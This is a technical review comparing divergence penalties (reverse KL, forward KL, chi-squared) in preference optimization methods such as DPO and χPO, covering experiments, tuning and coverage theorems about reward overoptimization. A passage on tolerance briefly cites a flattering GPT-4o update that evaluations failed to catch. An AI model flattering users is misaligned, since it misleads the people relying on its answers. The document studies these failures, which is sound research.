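*Generalized Preference Optimization* compares six losses on summarization, plotting win rate against reverse KL to account for drift. The curves are similar, which supports the view that the choice of divergence matters little. Three of the losses are those of DPO, IPO and SLiC. The others are the exponential, truncated quadratic and Savage losses, which come from older work on classification.

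However, all six use the same divergence. The paper proves that a policy that exactly minimizes any of these losses is optimal under a reverse KL penalty, for the reward function that minimizes the same loss on the preference data. The similar curves therefore suggest that changing the loss doesn't change the gold reward at equal drift, but they can't show whether the same is true of changing the divergence to chi-squared.

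The test was otherwise fairly thorough. The gold model relabelled all the training pairs. Each policy then trained for 20,000 steps at one of two learning rates and was evaluated every 2,000 steps. For DPO's loss, β ranged from 0.01 to 100. On 256 prompts, the gold model compared each policy's summaries with those of a policy trained online against the same gold model. With that many prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between the losses might not show in the plots. The exponential loss looked slightly better than the rest, but the paper cautions that this may not be statistically significant and reports no spread across seeds.

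A second experiment used the original human preference labels, with a prompted PaLM 2 model as the judge on 2,000 examples. The losses again had similar peak performance, and in direct comparisons at β = 0.1 they were about equally good. Almost all of them did best at a β between 0.1 and 1, well below the value of about 10 that worked best for most of them in the synthetic experiment. Reusing that value would have hurt performance more than picking the wrong loss. The paper concludes that the right β appears to matter more than the loss.

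The same paper has a toy example with three possible responses, in which the first always beats the other two in the data and the second always beats the third. At β = 1, the DPO, exponential and Savage losses push the policy towards giving only the first response, while the squared, truncated quadratic and hinge losses keep it much closer to the reference policy. On real summaries, where preferences are less one-sided, the losses differed mainly in which β worked best. Small constructed examples that favor chi-squared, including the one with three responses, could mislead in the same way.

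### Reward and diversity under other divergences

Wang and colleagues changed the divergence itself. Their method, f-DPO, replaces the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward with the f′ of another divergence. They tested reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and three members of the α-divergence family, which runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. They left out chi-squared, which their derivation doesn't cover.

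In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored them. f-DPO earned higher reward than PPO at the same divergence from the reference policy. This result compares training methods more than divergences. Wang and colleagues used one β, 0.1, for f-DPO and four coefficients for PPO. PPO also trained directly on the classifier that produced the final scores, so it had no flawed proxy to exploit. The experiment therefore can't show whether any divergence protects against overoptimization.

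Reverse KL did have a practical advantage. When Wang and colleagues subtracted a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty from PPO's reward in the usual way, training became unstable, though moving the penalty into the loss helped. These two penalties vary much more from response to response than reverse KL's log density ratio does, which makes it harder for PPO to learn to predict future reward.

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They sampled 25 responses per prompt to measure diversity. In the table, higher entropy means the policy is less certain of its next words, and the last column is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

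| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Reverse KL is the most accurate and the least diverse, while forward KL is the least accurate and the most diverse. Accuracy here is apparently the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Because f′ always increases, this equals the share in which the preferred response has the higher density ratio. It measures how well the policy ranks responses it didn't write, which may not match the quality of the responses it generates.

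The ranking was different when GPT-4 judged the policies' own answers. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Jensen–Shannon beat reverse KL despite its slightly lower accuracy. It also beat the α-divergence, which did slightly better than forward KL. Whether reverse KL has the higher peak therefore depends on the measure.

The diversity results may also partly reflect how far each policy moved from the reference policy. Suppose labelers prefer one response to another 75% of the time, and β is 0.1. To fit that rate under reverse KL, the policy must multiply the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's by about 59,000. Under forward KL, it can leave the preferred response's probability unchanged and cut the rejected one's to a twelfth of its old value. At the same β, forward KL can therefore fit the same preferences with a much smaller change, which may partly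 explain why its policies are more varied. A reverse KL policy with a larger β would also have kept more of the reference policy's variety. Wang and colleagues varied β when they measured how well the policies' confidence matched their accuracy, but the table of diversity results has only one row per divergence.

Sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, had a larger effect on diversity than the divergence did. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.4 increased reverse KL's share of distinct word pairs from 0.151 to 0.657, while switching to forward KL at a temperature of 1.0 raised the share only to 0.210. Jensen–Shannon scored 0.644 at 1.4, slightly below reverse KL. Wang and colleagues do not report answer quality at that temperature, and such varied text could easily be worse.

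### A missing equal-drift test

None of these experiments compares chi-squared with reverse KL at equal drift on a learned reward. The language-model experiment in *Correlated Proxies* could do so with modest changes, since the code is public and the policy has only 1.4 billion parameters. The sweep produced 90 trained policies, one for each combination of penalty, coefficient and seed. Sampling fresh answers from each policy and computing its reverse KL using next-token probabilities would give two curves of gold reward against drift. The experiment would also need a third set of runs that subtract the log density ratio from the reward in the standard way, with extra coefficients close to the point of collapse. GPT-4o-mini or another independent judge should score every policy, because the collapsed KL run suggests that the gold reward model's scores don't always reveal a failure.

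## How much the answer depends on hyperparameter search

The sceptic's argument also assumes that a developer can find a good setting for reverse KL with reasonable effort. If that search is hard, a penalty that works at most settings is valuable even when its best policy is no better than reverse KL's. The χPO experiment gives the clearest example.

### χPO and DPO at six settings

Huang and colleagues trained their Pythia model with χPO and with DPO, at two values of β and for one, two or four epochs (passes through the data). They used GPT-4o to judge how often the final policy's summaries beat a baseline. The table gives the win rate in percent, with the standard error over three seeds.

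| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO has the higher average in every row. But both methods do best at a β of 0.05 and one epoch, which Huang and colleagues call a standard setup for DPO, and there the gap is only 0.7 points with a standard error of about 2.5. The large gaps all come from training for longer or with a weaker penalty. The experiment therefore shows that χPO tolerates bad settings far better than DPO does, and gives almost no evidence that it has a higher peak.

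The table may also understate DPO's peak, because it covers only final checkpoints. Huang and colleagues recorded win rates every 250 steps over two epochs, and DPO peaked after about half an epoch, then declined. A developer could have kept the checkpoint from the peak, but the curve was noisy there, so early stopping might gain less than it seems to.

A wider grid would include larger values of β. Suppose labelers prefer one response to another 75% of the time, so the two implicit rewards should differ by log 3. To fit this at β = 0.05, DPO has to raise the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's by a factor of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. At β = 0.005 the factor is 3²⁰⁰. Training stops long before reaching these factors, so at such values of β the learning rate and the number of steps limit DPO's drift much more than β does.

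χPO can fit the same preference by leaving the rejected response alone and making the preferred one about 20 times as likely at β = 0.05, or 215 times as likely at β = 0.005. DPO would need a β of about 0.37 and 0.20 to aim for the same two changes. For this pair, then, a tenfold cut in χPO's β is equivalent to cutting DPO's β by a little less than half. Some of χPO's tolerance is simply a matter of how its coefficient translates into drift, and a DPO sweep from 0.1 to 1 would cover the region where the two methods aim for similar policies. *Generalized Preference Optimization* found most losses at their best in that range when it trained on human judgments of summaries.

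χPO can overoptimize too, since its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8.1 points between two and four epochs. After four epochs it did better with the weaker penalty, by about two standard errors, which is the opposite of what the formulas for optimal policies would suggest. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the values in the table span only one.

### What tolerance is worth

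A developer who picks one of the six settings at random has an expected win rate of 52.6% with χPO and 27.1% with DPO. The worst setting gives 48.0% with χPO and 0.5% with DPO. A developer who can't observe gold reward while tuning is in a somewhat similar position, because the proxy reward keeps rising after gold reward peaks and so can't be used to decide when to stop. For that developer, χPO is the safer choice, even if a perfect search would make the two methods equal.

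A developer would reject a policy that loses 199 comparisons out of 200 after reading a handful of its summaries. The drop from 55.8% to 50.3% when DPO trains for a second epoch is a more realistic danger. To detect a drop of that size at two standard errors, a developer needs about 660 judged comparisons for each checkpoint. These cost little with a judge model but take a long time with human judges.

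Such a check works only if the judge doesn't make the same errors as the proxy. Tolerance would be most valuable when evaluations don't detect the problem, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o update. The χPO experiment can't measure that benefit, because the judge that reveals DPO's failures could also have been used to tune DPO.

### What a well-tuned baseline includes

Tuning β alone isn't enough. A reverse KL baseline counts as well tuned if the developer has dealt with all of the following:

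- **β.** Sweep it as in the comparison protocol, with values a constant factor apart, and then add values around the best one.
- **Learning rate.** Sweep it together with β, since it can control drift when β is small. Two methods that share a learning rate have not necessarily had equal treatment. Near the reference policy, for example, χPO's implicit reward changes twice as fast with log probability as DPO's does at the same β.
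- **Training length and checkpoint selection.** Train past the peak, and use the same rule to pick a checkpoint for every method.
- **Reward scale.** Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.
- **KL estimator.** Check that the formula in the code gives the gradient of reverse KL as well as the right average.
- **Penalty placement.** State whether the penalty is part of the reward or a separate term in the loss.

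The last three can interact. Some algorithms divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which also rescales the penalty if it is already part of the reward. If the penalty is in the loss instead, only the reward is rescaled, so the effective strength of the penalty differs from prompt to prompt. Periodic reference resets change the objective, so they are more than a tuning choice.

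### Three estimators and two places to put them

Training code usually estimates reverse KL from the tokens that the policy samples. Let u be the density ratio of a sampled token. The common estimators are

k1 = log u, k2 = ½(log u)², k3 = log u + 1/u − 1.

The average of k1 is exactly reverse KL, although single values can be negative. k3, the formula behind Laidlaw and colleagues' KL term, has the same average and is never negative. k2 is also never negative, but its average is close to reverse KL only when the ratios are close to 1.

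A developer can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, where it multiplies the gradient of log π, or add it to the loss, where the training code differentiates it. The true gradient of reverse KL is the average of log u times the gradient of log π, so a correct penalty needs log u as its multiplier. Any constant added to the multiplier averages out. The table gives the multiplier for each choice when the policy trains on its own fresh samples, considering each token separately.

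| Estimator | Multiplier in the reward | Multiplier in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | log u: correct | 1: no penalty on average |
| k2 | ½(log u)²: wrong | log u: correct |
| k3 | log u + 1/u − 1: reverse KL minus forward KL | 1 − 1/u: forward KL |

For longer responses, using k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient at each token but omits that token's effect on the drift of later ones. Using k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct full gradient, which can be checked by adding across either row.

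k3 in the reward is the most dangerous option in the table. It pushes reverse KL down and forward KL up, and near the reference policy the two effects almost cancel, leaving little restraint. Further away, suppose the policy samples a token that it has made 100 times rarer. The penalty is then about 94, so the update makes the token rarer still.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the four combinations of k1 and k3. They first confirmed the errors in the gradients on a small model of binary sequences, for which they could calculate the exact answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with automatically checked answers:

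- k1 in the reward trained stably and gave the best results.
- k1 in the loss was unstable at several values of β. Its gradient averages to zero but still adds noise.
- k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β from 0.05 to 1.
- k3 in the loss was stable but gave weaker results than k1 in the reward.

At β = 0.05, Qwen's average score was 6% higher in relative terms with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss on two maths benchmarks, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were about 16% on maths and 4% on the science subjects. These comparisons use equal β, which doesn't imply equal drift. Both methods did worse as β increased, so 0.05 may not have been the best value for either. Shah and colleagues therefore show that the implementation matters at a given setting, but leave open how much of the gap a full sweep would close.

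This matters for the dispute over divergences because group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, includes k3 in its loss. A paper that adopts this default and reports beating "KL" may have beaten a penalty that acts like forward KL, as Laidlaw and colleagues may have done.

Many large training runs save time by generating responses with a slightly older copy of the policy, in which case none of the four combinations gives an exact gradient. In tests where the copy was up to 20 updates old, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss still kept training stable, while runs with no penalty became unstable.

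### What happens when every method gets a sweep

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger tuned comparisons of DPO and its relatives. It covers eight methods, with at least six values of β and usually four learning rates tried for each. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the eighth won 87%.

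That eighth method, ASFT, shows how much tuning can change a ranking. Its original version has no β, and when Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, the win rate rose by 43.4 points. A comparison with the original version would have made ASFT look like a failure, even though most of the gap came from the missing hyperparameter. ORPO, which also originally lacked a β, gained 7 points from the same change.

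Differences between the methods were clearer on harder tasks. Four of the methods, including DPO and IPO, use pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. The other four push the two scores up and down separately. On ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general instructions scored 19.0% to 21.5% with the pairwise methods and 13.5% to 17.3% with the others. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, every method performs similarly to DPO or worse. The other three pairwise methods scored slightly above DPO on ArenaHard, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

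They also plotted quality against KL for the 8-billion-parameter model. Pairwise methods reached higher quality on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, though the intervals again overlapped. These results support the sceptic's claim that many reported improvements disappear once the baseline gets a proper hyperparameter search. But most of the comparisons are between loss functions or ways of scoring a response, and none involves chi-squared.

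Gorbatovski and colleagues did change the divergence in one experiment, replacing DPO's logarithm with the function for forward KL and training Qwen2.5 models on pairs of maths solutions. The next table gives each method's average accuracy over six maths benchmarks, using the best setting found for that method.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 22.2% | 24.0% |
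| DPO (reverse KL) | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Forward KL, pairwise loss | 26.7% | 28.4% |

A change of divergence can matter even after tuning, and in this case reverse KL (DPO) did better than forward KL. But DPO had a larger search, with 24 combinations of β and learning rate at each model size, while forward KL had 12 for the smaller model and 6 for the larger. For the larger model, forward KL was not tried at the learning rate where DPO did best.

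### Tuning that favors one side

Unequal searches can be hard to spot. DPO also beat its variants in *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024). *PORT* trained the 11-billion-parameter Falcon2 model on correct solutions to maths problems, each paired with a rejected version in which digits had been changed at random. On the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths, DPO reached 58.9%, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO, which scores responses individually, 54.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the lead over IPO is weak evidence by itself.

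Lahlou and colleagues describe their tuning of each method as extensive, but they tuned DPO more than the others. For DPO they tuned the optimizer, the learning rate, the number of epochs and β. For IPO and KTO they tuned only β and reused DPO's learning rate and number of epochs. For ORPO they searched 18 combinations of two hyperparameters, and the best combination had the smallest value of both. That combination's learning rate was 800 times smaller than DPO's, and the resulting model scored almost exactly the same as it did before preference training, so the training probably changed it very little. The grid had no learning rate between 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁶, where a better value might lie.

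They also chose settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, which they used again for the final scores. This makes every method's score somewhat too high and helps the methods with the largest searches most.

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, searched automatically for better objectives. They used a simulated four-legged robot that could already walk and had to learn to walk without using one leg. They generated preference pairs from the true reward, which they could also measure exactly. The search covered Bregman divergences, a family that includes reverse KL but not chi-squared. At each step of the search, they trained 256 agents with slightly different objectives and scored them by true reward.

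When the search kept DPO's loss and varied only the divergence, it arrived back at DPO. With 10% of the labels flipped, the objective it found scored 3190 ± 62 against 3082 ± 80 for standard DPO, a difference within the noise. When the search could also change the loss, the score rose to 3490 ± 95. In this setting, even a very large search found no clear benefit from changing the divergence alone, which supports scepticism about whether the choice matters. However, the task has no separately learned reward model and is very different from language modelling.

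The objectives with a learned loss did poorly when Alfano and colleagues applied them to language models. They think these objectives had overfitted to the robot task, a risk for any method that goes through thousands of trials on one benchmark.

Alfano and colleagues' main language-model comparison has the opposite problem, since every method used β = 0.05. For SimPO, which has no reference policy, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best β ranged from 0.5 to 20, depending on the model and task. It was 2 for a Mistral model of the same size as one that Alfano and colleagues used. If both groups scale the scores in the same way, SimPO ran at a fortieth of a good value on that Mistral model. Alfano and colleagues' new method beat it by 13.5 points, and some of that lead could come from β.

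### The best of many noisy runs

Extra runs help a method even when every setting is equally good. Suppose two regularizers have exactly the same true win rate at every setting, and each measured win rate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a paper reports the best of k runs, its expected error is:

| Runs (k) | Expected excess of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
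| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

A new penalty with 20 runs will therefore beat a baseline with 5 by 1.4 points on average. Because all 25 runs are equally likely to score highest, the new penalty also wins 80% of the time. The best run's expected lead over the average run grows roughly with the square root of the log of the number of runs, so a developer can't remove it by giving both methods a few more runs.

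Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes this bias if the reported score uses only the new runs. A method that was tried with more settings still has an advantage, because its search is more likely to have included a good one. A developer can give both methods the same number of runs, or plot the expected best score against the size of the search. Trial runs made while developing a new method should count toward its search too, although papers seldom list them.

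This calculation can also show when an unequal search has too small an effect to explain a result. In the forward KL experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model, scores varied by about 0.3 points between seeds. With that much noise, taking the best of 24 runs instead of 6 would add only about 0.2 points, but DPO led by 4.4. Lucky selection therefore doesn't explain the gap, though the missing learning rate might account for more of it. By contrast, χPO's lead of 0.7 points over DPO at the best setting is well within the noise, even though both methods had the same number of runs.

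### What a sweep costs

A proper search is feasible for models of moderate size. Each run by Gorbatovski and colleagues took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs. For DPO on the Llama models, they tried six values of β and three learning rates, so one sweep of 18 runs took 18 to 36 GPU-days. All their experiments together used about 651 GPU-days.

A developer with a much larger model may be able to do only one full run and have to choose β from smaller experiments, but the best value doesn't carry over reliably. In the same study, DPO's best β was 0.05 for Reddit summaries, the value that Huang and colleagues used, and 0.1 for maths with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On general instructions, it was 0.01 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.003 for the 8-billion-parameter one. These differences are uncertain because neighboring values may have scored almost as well, but a developer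 could easily choose a β that is off by a factor of three. A β that is too small does much more damage under reverse KL than under chi-squared, so a developer with one attempt has a reason to prefer chi-squared even if the two penalties would perform equally well after a full sweep.

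## What the coverage guarantees prove

Chi-squared has no clear lead in tuned experiments, so the strongest argument that the choice of divergence matters comes from theorems about learning from a fixed set of comparisons. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO needs only enough data to cover the policy it is compared with, and they construct cases in which DPO fails because of responses that rarely appear in the data.

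### Coverage and pessimism

Suppose the preference pairs come from the reference policy. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is its average density ratio,

C(π) = E_π[u] = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

C equals 1 for the reference policy itself. For a policy that always gives the same response, C is one divided by the reference policy's probability of giving that response. If that probability is one half, C is 2 and the dataset contains plenty of examples of the response. If it is 1 in 10,000, C is 10,000 and a small dataset probably contains none.

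Theorists use coverage to state how much data a method needs to match a comparator, which is any policy chosen as a benchmark. Under a single-policy guarantee, the amount depends on the comparator's coverage coefficient. An all-policy guarantee replaces this with the largest coefficient of any policy the method might output, which can be extremely large for a language model. A single-policy guarantee also rules out severe overoptimization, because the reference policy is itself a comparator with C = 1, so with enough data the trained policy can't end up much worse than the reference.

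Single-policy guarantees usually rely on pessimism, which values each option at the low end of what the data allow. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 0.7 ± 0.05 and another has 0.9 ± 0.5. A pessimistic learner compares 0.65 with 0.4 and picks the first, better-tested response. But trustworthy error bars are hard to get for a language model's rewards. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier pessimistic algorithms either relied on restrictive assumptions about the policies or were impractical to implement faithfully. Huang and colleagues argue that a chi-squared penalty can be used in place of the error bars.

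### Why chi-squared limits the reward error

Let e(y) be the proxy reward minus the gold reward, and let ε² be the average of e² under the reference policy. A reward model trained on enough reference responses should have a small ε. The trained policy's average error can still be large, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it:

E_π[|e|] = E_ref[u·|e|] ≤ √E_ref[u²] · √E_ref[e²] = ε·√C(π).

The last step uses the fact that the average of u² under the reference policy equals the average of u under π. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so Huang and colleagues apply the same argument to the error in the reward difference between a response from π and one from the reference policy.

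The earlier policy raises the probability of one response from one in a billion to one in a thousand. If the proxy overrates that response by 1,000 points and is right about everything else, ε is only 0.03, but the policy's average error is 1. C is about 1,000, so the bound is also about 1. No function of reverse KL could replace C in the inequality, because a policy can have a tiny reverse KL and an enormous error, as in catastrophic Goodhart.

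The inequality describes the worst case, though. It is exact only when the proxy's errors grow in proportion to the density ratio.

### The χPO theorem

Besides replacing DPO's logarithm with u + log u, the full χPO algorithm clips the difference between the two implicit rewards in each pair to lie between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible gold reward. The theorem makes three assumptions:

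- **Data.** The n preference pairs come from the reference policy, and their labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with gold rewards between 0 and R.
- **Realizability.** The set Π of policies that the model can represent includes the one that is optimal for the gold reward under the chi-squared plus KL penalty.
- **Bounded implicit rewards.** Under every policy in Π, the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V.

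Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO's gold reward falls short of any comparator's by no more than a constant times

ε·√C + β·C + ε²/β, where ε = V·e^(2R)·√( log(|Π|/δ) / n )

and C is the comparator's coverage coefficient. The bound holds for all comparators at once. With β = ε/√C, each of the three terms equals ε√C, so halving the shortfall takes four times as much data.

The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is far better than another, it wins nearly every comparison, so it is hard to tell from the labels how large the gap is.

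The proof has five steps.

1. Fitting the preference pairs makes the policy's implicit reward accurate on reference responses, with a mean squared error of about ε².
2. Any policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward under the matching penalty. χPO's policy therefore maximizes its implicit reward minus β times the chi-squared plus KL penalty, although training never optimizes that objective directly.
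3. On this penalized objective, χPO's policy scores at least as well as the comparator. Its shortfall in gold reward is therefore at most the amount by which the objective underrates the comparator plus the amount by which it overrates χPO's policy, both measured relative to the reference policy.
4. The objective underrates the comparator by at most ε√C plus the comparator's penalty, which is of order βC. This penalty is the bias, the price of restraining a policy that deserved to move.
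5. The objective overrates χPO's policy by at most ε√C′ − β(C′ − 1)/2, where C′ is that policy's own coverage coefficient. Completing the square shows that ε√C′ − βC′/2 never exceeds ε²/(2β), whatever C′ is. This remainder is the overoptimization error.

The divergence matters in the last step. The reward error can grow with the square root of C′, but the chi-squared penalty grows with C′ itself, so it offsets the error once C′ is large enough. Reverse KL is at most log C′, so a reverse KL penalty can't cancel the error in this way. Huang and colleagues also prove that the weight on the KL part of χPO's penalty can be any positive fraction of the chi-squared weight without changing the guarantee, so the guarantee comes from the chi-squared part.

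The theorem doesn't remove the need for tuning. The ideal β depends on the comparator's coverage C, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose β from the data. A developer who sets β = ε without knowing C gets a bound of order εC instead of ε√C.

### Four responses and a missing comparison

A weaker guarantee for DPO would not by itself prove that DPO does worse, so Huang and colleagues also give an example with one prompt, four possible responses and n preference pairs.

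| | Reliable | Rare good | Rare bad | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 1/2 | 1/(2n) | 1/(2n) | 1/2 − 1/n |
| Gold reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The only thing the learner doesn't know about the rewards is which of the two rare responses is the good one. In about 13% of datasets, neither rare response appears, so the data can't show which is good. The fit is then assumed to pick the wrong one. No method can be expected to find the rare good response from such data, but the reliable response has a coverage coefficient of only 2, so a sound method should come close to that response's gold reward of 0.5.

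Under DPO, with t = exp(1/(2β)), the probabilities of the four responses are proportional to t, 1/n, t²/n and 1 − 2/n, in the order of the table. The shortfall from 0.5 works out to

(t² + n − 3) / ( 2(t² + nt + n − 1) ).

If β is too large, the policy keeps producing filler. If β is at or below 1/(2 log n), the rare bad response becomes at least as likely as the reliable one, and for large n the shortfall is at least about a quarter. The best t is near √n. For χPO, each density ratio u solves u + log u = (fitted reward − λ)/β, which takes a short numerical calculation. The next table uses the best β for each method.

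| n | Method | Best β | Reliable | Rare bad | Filler | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | DPO | 0.22 | 83.4% | 8.2% | 8.3% | 0.082 |
| 100 | χPO | 0.069 | 95.7% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | DPO | 0.11 | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0098 |
| 10,000 | χPO | 0.042 | 99.93% | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0003 |

A hundred times as much data cuts DPO's shortfall by a factor of about 8 and χPO's by about 66. DPO's shortfall shrinks roughly like 1/√n and χPO's almost like 1/n, so the ratio between them grows with the dataset, and retuning β can't prevent this. DPO still converges here. The stronger claim, that no β gives DPO a good trade-off, rests on a more elaborate construction. Huang and colleagues report that DPO converges exponentially more slowly than χPO in that construction, even when each method uses its best β.

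The example also reproduces a puzzling effect that other researchers have seen in real DPO runs, in which preferred and rejected responses both become less likely during training. When β is below 1/(2 log n), DPO makes every response in the dataset less likely because probability moves to a response outside the dataset. χPO makes the reliable response more likely.

A guarantee that holds 95% of the time has to cover datasets where the fit picks the wrong rare response, because these would make up about 7% of datasets even if a coin toss settled the tie. This is so even though, as a sceptic could point out, the calculation covers only those datasets, and DPO benefits from favouring high scores when the fit picks the right rare response.

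The better reply is that reshaping the reward also works here. If scores are capped at the highest score in the dataset, which is 0.5, the shortfall under reverse KL approaches 1/(2(n + 1)) as β goes to zero. That is 0.005 at n = 100 and 0.00005 at n = 10,000, less than χPO's shortfall in both cases. This works because the exploit never appears in the data, whereas an overrated response that did appear would raise the cap.

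### A lower bound on gold reward

The χPO theorem covers one algorithm, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound for any policy, however it was trained. Their bound depends on how well the proxy and gold rewards correlate under the reference policy. Let r be that correlation, assumed positive, and let P and G be the proxy and gold rewards, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy.

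The bound follows from a short argument. Write P = r·G + √(1 − r²)·W, where W is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the gold reward. W also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so by Cauchy–Schwarz its average under a policy π is at most √χ², the square root of π's chi-squared divergence. Rearranging gives

E_π[G] ≥ (1/r) · ( E_π[P] − √(1 − r²)·√χ² ).

This suggests maximizing proxy reward minus σ√(1 − r²) times the square root of chi-squared, where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The penalty weakens as the proxy improves and disappears if the proxy is perfect. The bracketed expression is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that exactly maximizes this objective can't earn less gold reward than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues caution that it might not earn more either.

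In the earlier three-response example, where C is the rare exploit, r is 0.91 and the suggested coefficient is 0.12. Without a sweep, the resulting policy has a gold reward of about 0.90, close to the 0.94 from the best-tuned chi-squared penalty.

But the formula needs an accurate r, which is hard to get when the worst errors are rare. A developer who collects gold ratings for 200 reference responses has an 82% chance of never seeing C. If C is missing, the proxy looks perfect on the rated responses, so the formula gives a coefficient of zero, and training without a penalty leads to the exploit.

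A similar bound holds for reverse KL if the tails of W are no heavier than a standard normal variable's, meaning that E_ref[exp(tW)] ≤ exp(t²/2) for every t. A standard inequality then limits the average of W under π to √(2·KL), so twice the reverse KL can replace chi-squared in the bound. At large drift, twice the reverse KL can be much smaller than chi-squared, which makes the reverse KL bound tighter. The theoretical case for chi-squared is therefore strongest when the proxy's errors have heavy tails, as in catastrophic Goodhart.

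For agents that act over many steps, the chi-squared divergence in the theorem compares the states and actions that the two policies reach. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on actions alone can almost never support a bound of this kind.

### Fast rates for reverse KL

More recent theory gives reverse KL better guarantees than the χPO paper might suggest. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning with a reverse KL penalty can succeed under single-policy coverage, and that the data needed to reach an error of s grows like 1/s, compared with 1/s² in the χPO theorem. The main analysis uses noisy reward ratings, and the paper extends it to comparisons.

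This result gives the sceptic only limited support because its algorithm, KL-PCB, differs from the standard recipe. KL-PCB fits a reward model, subtracts an uncertainty penalty that is larger for responses the data cover poorly, and then applies the exponential tilt. The pessimism comes from this change to the reward rather than from reverse KL.

The error s is also a shortfall in the regularized objective, which is gold reward minus β times reverse KL. This makes the fast rate possible, because the objective is nearly flat near its peak. A reward error of size e therefore lowers the objective by only about e²/β, and average squared errors shrink like 1/n.

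The guarantee implies a bound on gold reward. If a policy is within s of the best value of the regularized objective, its gold reward falls short of a comparator's by at most s + β·KL, where KL is the comparator's reverse KL from the reference policy. Keeping the two terms about equal requires shrinking β in proportion to s, so the data requirement, which grows like 1/(βs), again grows like 1/s². Zhao and colleagues likewise note that no rate better than 1/s² is possible for reward alone. The data requirement also depends on how well the data cover the policy that is optimal under the penalty, and that policy's largest density ratio can grow exponentially in 1/β.

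Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, found how small β can be before the fast rate is lost, for a finite set of prompts and responses. Let K be the number of prompts times the number of responses times the optimal policy's largest density ratio. Up to logarithmic factors, KL-PCB's error is K/(βn) when β is above √(K/n), and √(K/n) when β is below it. With K/n = 0.01, for example, the error is of order 0.01 at β = 1 and of order 0.1 at any β of 0.1 or less. They also prove nearly matching lower bounds, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) establishes the same pattern for forward KL, with a fast rate under single-policy coverage that disappears when the penalty is weak.

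*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that the standard recipe of fitting a reward and tilting the policy towards it, without pessimism, also achieves the fast rate. This is because a reverse KL penalty keeps every candidate optimum within a bounded density ratio of the reference policy. The bound is exponential in 1/β, and Ji and colleagues list a factor of e^(1/β) in the resulting error. With rewards between 0 and 1, that factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

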